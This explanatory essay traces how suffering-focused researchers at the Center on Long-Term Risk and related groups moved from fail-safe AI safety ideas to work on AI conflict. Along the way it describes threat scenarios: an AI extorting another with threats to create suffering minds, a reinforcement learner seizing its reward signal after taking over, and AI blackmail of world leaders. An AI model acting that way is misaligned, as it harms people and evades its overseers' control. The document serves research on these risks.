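# Why suffering-focused researchers chose AI conflict over alignment, and whether their reasons held up

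## The groups, their values and the arguments for choosing a problem

Risks of astronomical suffering, or s-risks, are risks of events that would cause suffering in cosmically significant amounts. A small group of researchers, most of them connected with the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) in London, mainly aims to reduce these risks. At the end of 2019 the group published a research agenda on cooperation and conflict between powerful AI systems, and that became its main focus. Most other people who worried about advanced AI worked on alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. CLR's researchers judged that a few extra people would do more good working on conflict, because hardly anyone else studied it, people with other values had less reason to, and progress seemed possible.

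### The organisations

CLR's predecessor, the Foundational Research Institute (FRI), dates from July 2013, according to the *Center on Long-Term Risk* entry on the EA Forum. The forum is the discussion site of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to look for ways to do the most good. FRI began as a project of the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF), which coordinated the movement in German-speaking countries until it handed off that work in 2018. In its plans for 2020, EAF adopted the new mission of building a global community of researchers working to reduce s-risks, and announced that it would change its name.

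The Center on Long-Term Risk (2020) announced its new name on 6 March 2020. It explained that "Foundational Research Institute" had come to seem confusing and grandiose for a small group that also made grants, ran workshops and advised people on careers. "Effective Altruism Foundation" no longer described the work, and people mixed it up with the Centre for Effective Altruism. The staff and their friends considered more than 600 names. They left out the word "suffering" because academics tended to associate it with direct charity or activism, and used it in the tagline and mission statement instead. The notice also records the move to London and Jesse Clifton's appointment as research director.

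By the end of 2020 the merged organisation had about ten full-time-equivalent staff, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Plans for 2021 & Review of 2020*, and a budget of $1.83 million for 2021. The staff included grantmakers and operations staff as well as researchers. The legal entities kept the EAF name, and at the end of 2021 CLR became an independent British charity, according to its *About us* page.

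The Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS) is a separate and smaller organisation. Magnus Vinding, a Danish writer on ethics with a degree in mathematics, and Tobias Baumann, a former quantitative trader who had done research on cooperative AI at University College London, founded it in 2020. Vinding says in *About* that he left in 2026 to do independent research. The CRS *Team* page lists Brian Tomasik, whose 2013 essay on astronomical future suffering started the subject, as an adviser. CRS relies entirely on individual donations and set out to raise $200,000 at the end of 2025. The posts on its front page, *How can we best reduce suffering?*, cover moral philosophy, political institutions, wild animals and the welfare of AI systems, and one from April 2026 discusses whether people who want to reduce suffering should focus on AI at all. A strong concern with suffering therefore does not by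 itself lead to a focus on AI, still less on conflict between AI systems, and CLR needed further arguments to choose that problem.

### Suffering-focused ethics and s-risks

Suffering-focused ethics gives preventing suffering priority over creating happiness. Its concern is usually severe suffering and not discomforts, as Knutsson and Vinding note in their introduction to the subject. Anthony DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* sets out the main versions. On some, suffering weighs more than happiness, so an act that adds suffering needs a much larger gain elsewhere to be acceptable. Negative utilitarians go further and hold that no gain makes up for certain forms of suffering. Others accept the Asymmetry, the view that creating a miserable life is bad while creating a happy one is at best neutral. CLR officially takes one of the milder positions, that large amounts of happiness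 cannot easily outweigh extreme suffering, and commits itself to pluralism about values and to cooperation.

The definition of s-risk quoted at the start comes from the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), an essay by David Althaus and Lukas Gloor that CLR last edited in August 2019. By "significant" they mean significant relative to expected future suffering, which is the average across possible futures, weighted by probability. They count only "action-relevant" suffering, which DiGiovanni explains as suffering over which intelligent life originating on Earth may have some control. A catastrophe larger than all the suffering in Earth's history would therefore not qualify if far larger sources of suffering were both likely and action-relevant. Anything that qualifies is bound to matter a great deal on suffering-focused values, but the definition does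 not settle whether anyone can do anything about it.

Nick Bostrom's 2002 definition of existential risk covers events that would annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Althaus and Gloor distinguish s-risks from existential risks with the example of an event that creates 10²⁵ unhappy beings in a future already holding 10³⁵ happy ones. This would be an s-risk, but it would barely reduce the future's overall potential.

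They also explain why someone with suffering-focused values might not join the effort to prevent human extinction. If humanity survives, the future will contain both happiness and suffering. Whether that is a gain depends on one's exchange rate, meaning how much happiness it takes to counterbalance a given amount of suffering. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a person expects 100 units of happiness for each unit of suffering but needs 1,000 to counterbalance it. For that person, a higher chance of survival makes things worse in expectation. Althaus and Gloor thought that future happiness would probably exceed future suffering, plausibly by quite a bit, if the two are weighted equally. They rejected the ratio of a million to one that some prominent effective altruists had given them in conversation.

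### A ransom refused

Conflict work is research on preventing destructive bargaining failures, coercion and carried-out threats between powerful AI systems or the people who use them. People who care about suffering in particular are interested in this research because of the threats.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that system B acts for people who care about the welfare of all minds, and that system A wants some of B's computing capacity and is indifferent to suffering. A threatens to create a great many suffering digital minds unless B hands over capacity worth 30 units. Carrying out the threat would leave A 5 units worse off, and B regards the suffering as being as bad as a loss of 60. A has bound itself in advance to follow through, since nobody gives in to a threat they expect the other side to drop. B cannot check this, and puts the chance that A will follow through at 30 per cent.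 Refusing therefore gives B an expected loss of 18 units, less than the 30 demanded, so B refuses. A had calculated that the demand was worth making if the chance of B giving in was more than one in seven, because the possible gain of 30 units would then outweigh the possible loss of 5. A now carries out the threat, although both systems acted sensibly on what they believed.

A ends up 5 units worse off and B 60. A vast number of minds suffer, although neither system valued suffering for its own sake. The 2016 essay had already described the mechanism in one sentence, on how a side without compassion could extort one that has it. DiGiovanni connects it to the political scientist James Fearon's explanation of why rational states go to war even though both would have preferred a settlement, and reasons that the same causes of conflict should apply to advanced AI systems if they behave like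 rational players.

The conflict in the example could happen even if both AIs were aligned. B does exactly what its developers want, and A has leverage over it because B cares about other minds. A might be perfectly aligned too, with an owner who told it to get the capacity by any means. DiGiovanni therefore holds that solving alignment is neither sufficient nor necessary for preventing s-risks from AI. He grants that the two problems overlap, since an unaligned system might be especially willing to start a conflict. But he thinks progress on alignment could also help a malevolent person control a powerful system, or could produce a near miss, an AI whose goals are almost right and whose errors therefore involve sentient beings. He concludes that alignment work is unlikely to be robustly good for reducing s-risks. Conflict researchers looked for more specific remedies. One was surrogate goals,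 which would draw threats towards something harmless. Another was safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how agents bargain that leave every party at least as well off.

### Neglectedness

A serious problem is not necessarily one that a particular person should work on. CLR had three arguments for working on AI conflict beyond its seriousness. Writers on the subject often treat them as one argument, but they depend on different facts and can fail separately.

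Neglectedness is how little effort a problem receives. It matters because people tend to take the best opportunities first, so early effort usually achieves more than late effort. Tractability is how much progress a given amount of added effort produces. *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, by 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation within effective altruism, multiplies scale, solvability and neglectedness to estimate the good done per extra person. Scale is the good that solving the whole problem would do. Solvability, its word for tractability, is the fraction of the problem that doubling the effort would solve. Neglectedness is measured as the proportional increase in effort from adding one person, which is 20 per cent in a field of 5 and 1 per cent in a field of 100. If solvability is close to zero, so is the product, however few people work on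 the problem. 80,000 Hours gives ageing as an example. It causes almost two thirds of ill health worldwide and few institutes study its causes, partly because many scientists think the problem very hard to solve.

A worked case makes the argument easier to test. The numbers are invented. Let the value of a field grow as its weight times the logarithm of its headcount, where the weight rolls scale and tractability into one number. One more person then adds roughly the weight divided by the headcount. With 100 people on alignment and 5 on conflict, a newcomer adds a hundredth of alignment's weight or a fifth of conflict's. Conflict wins unless alignment is weighted more than 20 times as heavily. (The division is an approximation that works best for small changes. Going from 5 people to 6 is a big step, and the exact logarithms put the threshold nearer 18.)

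The logarithm comes from Owen Cotton-Barratt, who argued in a post for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute that in areas with many disparate problems, returns tend to vary logarithmically with resources "over a reasonable range". Part of his evidence was that new drug approvals in the United States had accumulated at a roughly steady rate while spending on research grew exponentially. He was also clear about where the rule should fail, at the very start and the very end of a field. He cited work by Roland Wagner-Döbler that had found logarithmic behaviour in mature fields and square-root behaviour in young ones, though it measured progress by counting first-rate contributors, which may be a poor proxy. In 2019 conflict work was certainly young, and alignment arguably was too. The choice of curve makes a large difference to the answer, as do the headcounts:

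| Returns in both fields | People on alignment | People on conflict | Conflict wins unless alignment's weight is more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 100 | 5 | 20 times conflict's |
| Logarithmic | 1,000 | 5 | 200 times |
| Logarithmic | 100 | 50 | 2 times |
| Square root | 100 | 5 | about 4.5 times |

The argument therefore assumes that returns diminish in a similar way in both fields and that the headcounts stay stable enough for the comparison to be meaningful. Both assumptions are doubtful. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact*, a post on the EA Forum, argues that diminishing returns alone do not guarantee that an additional researcher achieves more in the less crowded field. Returns can diminish in both fields but at very different rates. Alignment may also be a problem where partial progress is worth little until the solution is complete. In that case, the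 value of the hundred-and-first researcher depends on how near the solution is, which headcounts don't measure.

80,000 Hours also warns that narrowly defined problems tend to look more pressing than broad ones (malaria looks more pressing than "global health"), and conflict between AI systems is a much narrower problem than alignment. A headcount of 5 leaves out the economists and game theorists who study bargaining without considering AI. 80,000 Hours normally counts only direct effort and accounts for indirect effort by lowering its estimate of solvability, since others will already have tried many of the promising approaches. Using the low headcount without lowering solvability makes the case for working on conflict look better than it is.

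### Difference in values

The 105 people already at work may have split 100 to 5 between alignment and conflict because, on their values, alignment matters 20 times as much. If so, a newcomer who shares those values has no reason to prefer conflict and would think it right that so few people work on it, because importance divided by headcount is the same for both problems (20/100 = 1/5 = 0.2).

A suffering-focused newcomer might give alignment only twice the weight of conflict. By this person's values, one more researcher adds 0.02 by working on alignment and 0.2 by working on conflict, so a year of work on conflict does ten times as much good. The newcomer's concern for conflict relative to alignment is also ten times everyone else's. 80,000 Hours endorses the general rule that if you care about something X times more than the average person does, you should expect X times the impact, judged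 by your own values, from working on it.

Althaus and Gloor use both lines of thought in their 2016 essay. They attribute the small number of people working on s-risks mostly to mistakes. People avoid thinking about horrors, believe what they would like to be true, and have never heard of some of the ways AI could cause suffering. These are reasons for anybody to think the field too small, whatever their values, and Althaus and Gloor claim that s-risks are a plausible priority for many value systems. Their other argument depends on values. They compare preventing extinction to buying tickets in a lottery over possible futures, and say that the lottery appeals less the more one cares about suffering. Gloor later developed this argument by distinguishing downside-focused value systems, which in practice recommend mainly making bad futures less likely, from upside-focused ones, which recommend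 mainly making very good futures more likely.

The right response depends on which explanation is correct. If people stay away because they do not know about the problem, a good article might bring in ten researchers, and writing it would be more useful than studying bargaining. The argument for joining the field would then weaken with each new arrival. If people stay away because their values differ, articles will not recruit them in the same way, and those who hold the minority values should expect to keep doing most of the work.

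The values argument assumes that others have little reason of their own to prevent conflict between AI systems, and this is its weak point. A war between such systems would be a disaster on almost any values, and developers have a commercial interest in products that rivals cannot extort. DiGiovanni raises the general worry that work done for other reasons can also reduce s-risks, and gives the example of efforts against political polarisation, which many people support because they want governments to function. The difference in values should be widest for the kind of harm in the ransom example, where the victims are minds created in order to suffer. It is probably much smaller for AI conflict as a whole.

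### Comparative advantage

A person has a comparative advantage in a task if, compared with the other people available, they are relatively better at it than at another task. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that in a year Ines can produce 4 units of alignment work or 3 of conflict work, while Omar can produce 8 of alignment work or 2 of conflict work.

| Assignment | Alignment work | Conflict work |
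|---|---|---|
| Ines on alignment, Omar on conflict | 4 | 2 |
| Ines on conflict, Omar on alignment | 8 | 3 |
| Both on alignment | 12 | 0 |
| Both on conflict | 0 | 5 |

If the pair want any conflict work done, Ines should do it, even though she gets more done in alignment and would choose alignment if she considered only herself. She gives up one and a third units of alignment work for each unit of conflict work, while Omar gives up four. If they swapped places, they would get less of both kinds of work done.

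Whether the pair should do any conflict work depends on how much a unit of it is worth, which the example does not establish. If it is worth less than one and a third units of alignment work, both should stay in alignment. If it is worth between one and a third and four units, they should divide as in the second row, and above four, Omar should move to conflict work as well. That value has to come from neglectedness, values or some other judgment about the two problems, and comparative advantage then determines who works on which.

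It also assumes that skills transfer. Ines's 3 is a forecast about work she has not yet done. CLR's plans for 2021 called for game theory and multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several AI systems learn by trial and error alongside one another, and a philosopher or an expert on machine learning might know only one of these. If the problem came to require a different kind of work, the ranking could reverse even if no one's skills changed.

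A forecast of someone's impact should also account for their motivation. 80,000 Hours claims that the top performers in a field often have 10 to 100 times the impact of the median, and that someone who finds an area totally demotivating will achieve almost nothing in it. A person deeply troubled by extreme suffering may get more done on threats than an abler colleague who finds the topic morbid. That is a reasonable argument for suffering-focused people to take up the work, but it concerns only effort, and the work's technical demands require more than that.

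One can apply the same reasoning to whole value systems. Althaus and Gloor advised people who want to reduce s-risks to address what could go wrong rather than fight other people's efforts to ensure humanity's survival. DiGiovanni gives the example of two camps that lobby for and against space exploration. Their efforts cancel out, and both would do better to compromise. On this view, people who put survival first work on alignment, suffering-focused people work on conflict, and each side gets something it values from the other.

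Such a bargain is hard to accept for anyone whose exchange rate makes human survival look like a loss, because they have to tolerate work they think is harmful. The bargain is a trade only if the other side also does something it would not have done anyway. If alignment researchers would have gone on as before, and suffering-focused researchers would have chosen conflict because of their own values, there was no trade, and the appeal to a division of labour adds nothing to the argument from values.

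## 2013 to 2016: making AI failures less bad

Before anyone in the group proposed working on conflict, its members had to decide whether people who mainly want to reduce suffering should work on AI at all, and if so, on which part. Brian Tomasik took up the question first. He studied computer science, mathematics and statistics at Swarthmore College, worked as a software engineer at Microsoft from 2009 to 2013, and then co-founded FRI, according to the EA Forum's *brian tomasik*.

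### Tomasik's reasons for turning to AI

In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, Tomasik (2011) estimated a roughly 70 per cent chance that colonising space would cause more suffering than it prevented, not counting happiness. Settlers might take wild animals to other planets, and most wild animals die soon after birth. A civilisation that captured the energy of whole stars could run simulations detailed enough to contain minds. Its computers might also rely on "suffering subroutines", component programs so similar to the pain mechanisms of animal brains that they too would suffer.

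Tomasik expected someone to colonise space even if people like him tried to stop it, and thought that whoever did so would end up with most of the world's power. He therefore proposed a bargain in which suffering reducers would accept expansion into space and the other side would adopt stronger safeguards against suffering. In support he cited Robert Axelrod's tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. The most successful strategies in the tournaments never betrayed first. The group was therefore thinking about bargaining from the start, but between altruists with different values.

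AI became Brian Tomasik's main subject in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (2014), an essay he began that May. He had long regarded AI programs as a collection of hacks. Cognitive science changed his mind because the brain's algorithms looked just as simple, so he came to think that brains and AI programs differed only in degree. He now thought it about 75 per cent likely that humans would build human-level AI within roughly 300 years if no major disaster intervened. He chose AI over other technologies because he expected it to direct all of them eventually. He also knew of no detailed analysis of AI for people concerned mainly with suffering, and he saw many ways to help several value systems at once.

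He was much less sure which outcome such people should hope for. To compare a future run by a rogue AI with one run by an AI that reflects human values, he made up numbers in arbitrary units, with suffering as negative:

| Source | Rogue AI | Human-inspired AI |
|---|---|---|
| Suffering subroutines | −20 | −30 |
| Experiments and scientific simulations | −80 | −60 |
| Strange or extreme projects | −10 | |
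| Simulations that people value for their own sake | | −100 |
| Sadists with computing power | | −15 |
| Nature, preserved or simulated | | −3.2 |
| Physics that allows a larger universe | −100 | −70 |
| Unforeseen ways to reduce suffering | | +50 |
| Sum | −210 | −228.2 |

The human-inspired AI comes out slightly worse in these sums, which are not Tomasik's own. Elsewhere in the essay, which he revised several times up to 2019, he describes his first guess as leaning in its favour. Changing one assumption can shift the rogue AI's score by 150 units, far more than the gap of 18 between the two. Tomasik thought that a rogue AI that wanted to minimise something, such as cancer, might shrink the universe instead of enlarging it, which would change its −100 to perhaps +50.

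Tomasik's donations reflected the same uncertainty. In *my donations past and present*, on his website Reducing Suffering, he recounts giving to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, in 2009 for a research topic related to suffering. MIRI worked on the mathematics of safe AI. In 2010 he began to worry that its focus on extinction did harm, and he went back to funding a vegan charity. By 2014 he favoured MIRI again because its research could help all value systems reach a compromise. In *My Donation Recommendations*, he later put the chance that MIRI's work was good for reducing suffering at about 62 per cent, and the chance that it was bad at 38 per cent. Vinding reports in *Thoughts on AI pause* that Tomasik saw a 52 per cent chance that human control of advanced AI would mean less suffering than loss of control.

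In 2014 he suggested spending the first five to ten years of work on AI deciding whether suffering reducers wanted human-controlled AI at all, and only then networking and lobbying for safety research. But he also mentioned that they could make progress without an answer by favouring designs that would do less harm if control failed.

### Gloor's report of June 2016

That became the central idea of *Suffering-focused AI safety* (Gloor, 2016), a short FRI report in which Gloor credits Tomasik with the idea in the acknowledgements. Gloor admitted that FRI had spent too long on whether AI safety as a whole was good for suffering reducers. He now thought it more useful to divide the field up and look for the parts that were clearly good for them.

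He started from how much has to go right for a utopia nearly free of suffering:

1. The right people build the AI that gains a decisive advantage over its competitors.
2. They know how to give an AI good values, or how to make it learn them.
3. They have a satisfactory account of what those values are, stated directly or through a procedure for working them out.
4. They protect the AI against failures that are hard to foresee, and may also need the correct decision theory, meaning the rules by which it chooses between actions.

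Gloor thought that reaching utopia safely required success at all four, though luck might open other paths. Other people were already trying, and he hoped they would succeed. He wanted some people to prepare for failure, because failures could differ enormously in how much suffering they produced. He sorted the possible failures into three groups.

In *controlled AI gone bad*, the builders get the AI they wanted, but their values are the problem. They might not care about animal minds or unfamiliar digital ones, or they might want to punish an enemy group. They might give every living human a planet or a galaxy with no rules about what happens there, and some of the owners would be psychopaths. Gloor also included an AI that maximises happiness and makes no concessions to other values. It would dislike suffering, but it would tolerate a great deal as a by-product if preventing it meant losing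 more happiness. A more cooperative version might avoid most of that suffering by giving up a modest share of the happy simulations it would otherwise run, which he guessed at no more than 15 per cent.

*Near misses* happen when careful people make a mistake. An AI with the goal of filling the universe with happy, human-like beings might make them miserable because of a programming error or a loophole. It might also have the right concerns but go wrong because of faulty assumptions about the world. Tomasik had described such cases in 2014, and whether alignment research makes them more likely was disputed in the following years.

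*Uncontrolled AI* has goals that nobody intended, and Gloor assumed that these would usually have nothing to do with sentient beings. The suffering would come from what the AI built to achieve them, such as worker robots, or simulations of evolution run to estimate how common aliens are. Tomasik had argued in *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?* (2014) that even present-day programs trained by reward and punishment matter morally to a very small degree. Astronomical numbers of advanced versions would matter far more.

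Gloor concluded from this that an AI with a modest goal could cause more suffering than one with an ambitious goal. An AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible has a reason not to spend resources on anything else, including simulations. An AI whose goal is only to protect one paperclip needs few resources for that and could use the rest of the galaxy for precautions, research and strategic calculation. Gloor therefore recommended steering away from such "paperclip protectors".

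### The proposals

Gloor proposed, among other things, influencing the values of whoever ends up in control, by spreading concern for all sentient minds or by funding the AI project with the best values. FRI and others in effective altruism had already thought a lot about this. The newer ideas were what he called fail-safe measures, safeguards meant to reduce suffering if efforts to control the AI failed.

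Differential progress means solving the problems behind the worst near misses first, so that later advances in safety are unlikely to lead to one. Researchers would compare methods of giving an AI its values by how bad the result would be if each failed at its weakest point. For example, they could compare writing down an explicit goal with specifying a procedure by which the AI discovers the goal. Another question was whether corrigibility, an AI's willingness to accept correction from its makers, would reduce the risk of astronomical suffering.

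Gloor also wanted safety work on the AI designs whose failures would be worst. His main example was reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to obtain reward. DeepMind's recent successes with the method made it a plausible route to superintelligence. Such a system might learn to seize its own reward signal and set it to the maximum. A clever one could wait until it had taken over before doing this, then colonise space to keep the signal safe. It would resemble the paperclip protector, with vast resources and little use for them beyond that. Methods that let people interrupt such systems might therefore be especially valuable. His second example was AI modelled closely on human brains, whose human-like goals could produce near misses, but he expected it to arrive later and thought it less urgent.

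If control fails anyway, a backup goal might limit the damage. This simpler, less ambitious goal would take over if the AI's main goal did not meet certain safety criteria. Gloor thought it would be difficult to get people with different values to agree on the criteria, and to make the switch happen in the right circumstances. He thought the idea was most practical among researchers who already worried about safety, since they would be open to installing a backup goal.

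An AI project needs some goal to test its systems on. Gloor suggested finding "dummy goals" that are easy to program, interesting enough to measure progress, and fairly harmless if the system unexpectedly became superintelligent. Even a team that thought such a jump absurd could adopt one without giving up much, as long as it was about as useful for research as the goals the team would otherwise choose. Gloor did not name a goal that met all three conditions.

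### Is the worst easier to avoid than the best is to reach?

Gloor gave two reasons for choosing this work. It was neglected, and avoiding a subset of outcomes is easier than reaching one very specific outcome. That September, he and Althaus repeated the second reason in an essay on astronomical suffering published by the Center on Long-Term Risk. They compared creating a happy future without vast suffering to hitting a bull's-eye in the space of all possible outcomes.

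The first half of the comparison is persuasive. If each of Gloor's four conditions independently had a 50 per cent chance of holding (an invented figure), the chance of all four holding would be about 6 per cent. Raising one condition's chance to 60 per cent would increase that to only 7.5 per cent.

The other half does not follow from it. A small target is easy to miss by accident, but however small the target is, a person can only make a miss more likely by knowing which actions lead away from it. Suppose a measure lowers the chance of a terrible outcome by 2 percentage points if the reasoning behind it is right, and raises it by 2 points if the reasoning is backwards. With 90 per cent confidence in the reasoning, the expected reduction is 1.6 points. With 62 per cent, Tomasik's figure for MIRI, it is about half a point, and with 52 per cent it is 0.08.

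Gloor's own proposals show how easily a judgement about which AI failures are less bad can reverse. In a footnote he conceded that paperclip protectors might be easier to make deals with, and might then spend their spare resources on other agents' goals. That would weaken the reason for avoiding them. He meant his backup goal to be simple and unambitious, but a paperclip protector's goal is too. A backup would also have to limit the AI's expansion, which Gloor did not discuss. Tomasik thought an AI that minimises something was vastly preferable to one that maximises something. Yet an AI that had eliminated cancer and only needed to keep it eliminated might have as much spare capacity as a paperclip protector.

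Gloor argued that suffering reducers could be less choosy than other safety researchers and work on whichever design was most likely to produce superintelligence, since they only needed enough control to avoid the worst outcomes. He said this held only if uncontrolled AI would be worse, on average, than controlled or nearly controlled AI, so his argument also depended on the question he had hoped to set aside. Tomasik put the chance that a similar claim was true at just over 50%.

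The September essay raises another problem. Althaus and Gloor argued that vast suffering is fairly likely because it could come about in so many ways, but if so, avoiding it means closing many routes. With ten independent routes at 5 per cent each, the chance that at least one occurs is about 40 per cent, and closing one completely lowers it to 37. Their best answer is that the routes are not equally bad. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which FRI published that November, suggests that most expected suffering comes from a few rare scenarios, as most war deaths come from a few very large wars. If so, a small group could do a lot of good by closing one route, provided it picked the right one. The argument for tractability then depends on research that had hardly begun. Gloor presented his ideas as preliminary and said that more research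 into their feasibility would be valuable because it might turn up further distinctions.

Gloor also said that anyone who pursued safety work on particular designs had to make sure not to speed up AI development, either in general or in the hard-to-control approaches they were studying. This condition is demanding because he wanted people to study the designs most likely to succeed. A good method for controlling a reinforcement learner also makes it more useful, and a more useful system attracts more developers. He did not explain how a researcher could tell whether a project met the condition.

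### The small place of conflict

In his report, Gloor listed conflict last among three ways in which uncontrolled AI might cause suffering. If life is common in the universe, AIs spreading through space might eventually meet, and they might compromise or fight over resources where their territories touch. Gloor proposed no measure against such conflict and never mentioned threats or extortion. His concluding pages returned to fail-safe measures in general.

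Part of the reason is that he assumed one AI would gain a decisive advantage and an uncontrolled AI would take over as a single ruling power. That would leave nobody on Earth to threaten, and only aliens as possible opponents. Tomasik thought a gradual transition was more likely, in which many systems of similar ability might keep a balance of power for a time. The ransom example in the previous section requires such a world. But he too expected a single power in the long run, through either conquest or a stable agreement. When he discussed war in the 2011 essay, he also worried that AIs facing an opponent might plan by simulating battles in such detail that the simulated participants suffered, a risk that no peace treaty would remove.

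The November essay has the same emphasis. It lists warfare between spacefaring civilisations as one of four sources of suffering, and mentions extortion only as a way for an AI to gain power by blackmailing world leaders. The exception is the September essay's sentence on extortion, which may date from the August 2019 edit, shortly before CLR's research turned to conflict.

### What the group called neglected

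Gloor called worst-case safety work neglected but did not count the researchers working on it. His only comparison was between his own proposals: he thought differential progress was more neglected than influencing the values of controlled AI. He also wrote that the work was neglected even though moral views broadly agree that preventing vast suffering matters, and that virtually all other value systems would find fail-safe measures good or at worst unobjectionable. By his account, people had overlooked the work rather than rejected it because of their values. Althaus and Gloor also expected easy early gains, and wrote that CLR was the only organisation focused mainly on s-risks. Ten years later, Jon Leighton and David Veldran still argued in *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance* (2026) that discussions of AI safety should pay much more attention to suffering, including suffering that a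 technically aligned AI with present-day values might cause.

None of these writings describes alignment as crowded. Gloor argued that others were already aiming for the best case, which is a reason for a few people to do something else even if those others are also few. Tomasik came closest to saying so in 2014, when he predicted that society would "pick up the slack" as AI became a prominent topic. For that reason, he did not rate early work on AI issues astronomically above other projects. In February 2015 he added that the attention had arrived far sooner than he had imagined, after Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. But he was writing about public interest in AI risk, and in the same essay he recommended lobbying for more money for safety research.

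The group's advice to donors also makes it hard to attribute the stronger claim to them. The Effective Altruism Foundation, FRI's parent organisation, still recommended MIRI in its *Donation Recommendations 2018* (2018) because it thought MIRI's approach to alignment was the most likely to lead to safeguards against the worst risks. It also judged that MIRI could use considerably more money than other organisations in the field. Tomasik lowered his rating of MIRI a little that year because it had become less short of funds, while charities such as FRI had not. He was judging the next donation to one institute, and these documents leave open how many people worked on alignment.

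## 2017 to 2018: why researchers focused on extinction might underweight the worst outcomes

In 2016 Gloor wrote that virtually all value systems would welcome measures against vast suffering, or at least not object to them. If he was right, the people already working on AI safety might take such measures for their own reasons, and a small suffering-focused group would have little to add. Over the next two years he and his colleagues argued that almost everyone has reason to fear s-risks, but that most people would still prioritize something else.

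### What most value systems agree on

Kaj Sotala, a researcher at FRI who had earlier worked for MIRI, made the first half of this case with Gloor in a 2017 journal article, *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*. The article defined an s-risk as a risk of severe suffering that would vastly exceed all the suffering on Earth so far. That is usually an easier test to meet than CLR's current definition, which compares the suffering with the amount expected in the future.

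They sorted the possible outcomes by how much suffering each contained compared with happiness, then considered how a classical utilitarian, who counts happiness and suffering equally and adds them up, would judge each one.

| Outcome | What happens | Classical utilitarian's attitude |
|---|---|---|
| Astronomical suffering | At some time a fraction of the population suffers terribly, and the total dwarfs all the suffering in Earth's history | Avoid, but possibly accept |
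| Net suffering | At some time more people live mainly unhappy lives than mainly happy ones | Avoid, but possibly accept |
| Pan-generational net suffering | Over all the lives that anyone will ever live, the mainly unhappy outnumber the mainly happy | Avoid under all circumstances |

Other theories supply further objections. A believer in rights would say the victims have a right to better treatment. A prioritarian, who thinks it matters most to help whoever is worst off, would want to prevent the worst lives before improving good ones. Sotala and Gloor concluded that people with many different value systems share an interest in preventing s-risks. The argument reached people outside the suffering-focused groups when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, interviewed Sotala about the article on its podcast.

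The table also shows that this agreement commits people to little. A classical utilitarian wants to avoid astronomical suffering but may accept it in exchange for a larger amount of happiness. Sotala and Gloor reported Carl Shulman's argument that if future civilisations spend a fair amount of their resources on producing as much pleasure as possible per unit of energy, even a slight bias towards benevolence would make happiness outweigh suffering overall. They answered that the same technology could produce suffering just as efficiently, and that a civilisation might use it to extort others.

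Their practical advice began with ordinary alignment research, because most people do not want vast suffering and an AI with human values should prevent it. They repeated Gloor's proposal of a backup goal in case alignment failed, but warned that if this goal were to reduce suffering and several powerful AIs were competing, the others could create suffering to force concessions from the AI with that goal. They recommended research on extortion in economics, game theory and decision theory.

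### Why the two camps rank the same interventions differently

Gloor's EA Forum post *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems* (2018, last revised July 2021) relies on his distinction between downside-focused value systems, which in practice mainly recommend making bad futures less likely, and upside-focused ones, which put very good futures first.

The labels therefore depend on facts as well as values. A classical utilitarian has no special preference for happiness over suffering, but Gloor counted the view as upside-focused because he thought the future offered more happiness to create than suffering to prevent. If the future looked hopeless, the same person would become downside-focused without any change of values. Views that see little value in creating new happy people are mostly downside-focused. For people who do value it, Gloor put the cut-off between the two labels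 very roughly at the point where extreme suffering counts 100 times as much as the best possible happiness, and gave 1,000 as a more cautious figure. He stressed that happiness and suffering have no natural units, so any such ratio needs an explanation of what it compares.

His main example has two kinds of future, each with a probability of 10 per cent. In "business as usual", life on Earth goes on indefinitely as it is now. In "astronomical suffering", intelligent life from Earth colonises space and fills it with misery, with almost no happiness. One intervention, paradise creation, turns every business-as-usual future into a paradise without suffering. The other lowers the chance of astronomical suffering by one percentage point, and those futures become business as usual.

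Gloor gives no quantities, so suppose that business as usual contains 1 unit of suffering (ignoring its happiness), astronomical suffering contains a million, and paradise contains a million units of happiness. The expected gains, measured in units of suffering and rounded, are:

| Happiness needed to outweigh 1 unit of suffering | Paradise creation | One point less astronomical suffering |
|---|---|---|
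| 1 unit | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 10 units | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 100 units | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| No amount is enough | 0.1 | 10,000 |

People in the first and last rows agree about what each intervention would do but choose differently. The tie at 10 comes from the invented quantities. Gloor's higher cut-off depends on how good he expects the long-term future to be and how much anyone can change it.

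The camps also disagree about when their work would be finished. Gloor describes a flawed paradise in which 99 per cent of people flourish and 1 per cent live in constant misery. Suppose each miserable life is as intense as each happy one. If misery and happiness count equally, every hundred lives are worth as much as 98 happy ones. If misery counts 100 times as much, they are slightly worse than nothing, and if it counts 1,000 times as much, they are a catastrophe. Upside-focused researchers who brought about this future could reasonably feel that they had nearly succeeded.

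Gloor estimated that 80 to 93 per cent of catastrophes from engineered diseases or nuclear war would only delay the colonisation of space, because the survivors would rebuild. He concluded that preventing all such catastrophes would make colonisation 10 to 20 per cent more likely, and tentatively judged this unpromising or even harmful on downside-focused values. His figure holds only if a catastrophe is otherwise certain. If its chance is one in ten, preventing it makes colonisation at most about 2 per cent more likely, so the two camps have much less to disagree about. In any case, Gloor advised downside-focused people never to increase the risk of extinction, and to look for work that other value systems would also support.

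He treated AI as an exception because an AI that destroyed humanity would probably go on to colonise space for its own purposes, so failing to prevent extinction by AI could also mean failing to prevent vast suffering. Downside-focused people therefore could not dismiss alignment as just another way of preventing extinction.

### Gloor's verdict on alignment

Gloor thought alignment work was probably positive for downside-focused views, but with high variance. The case for it rests on the suffering that an indifferent AI would cause in its worker robots and simulations. An AI whose goals included concern for suffering would run fewer or coarser simulations and accept slightly less efficient robots. Whether digital minds can suffer is controversial, but he thought even a 5 per cent probability would matter a lot at such a scale.

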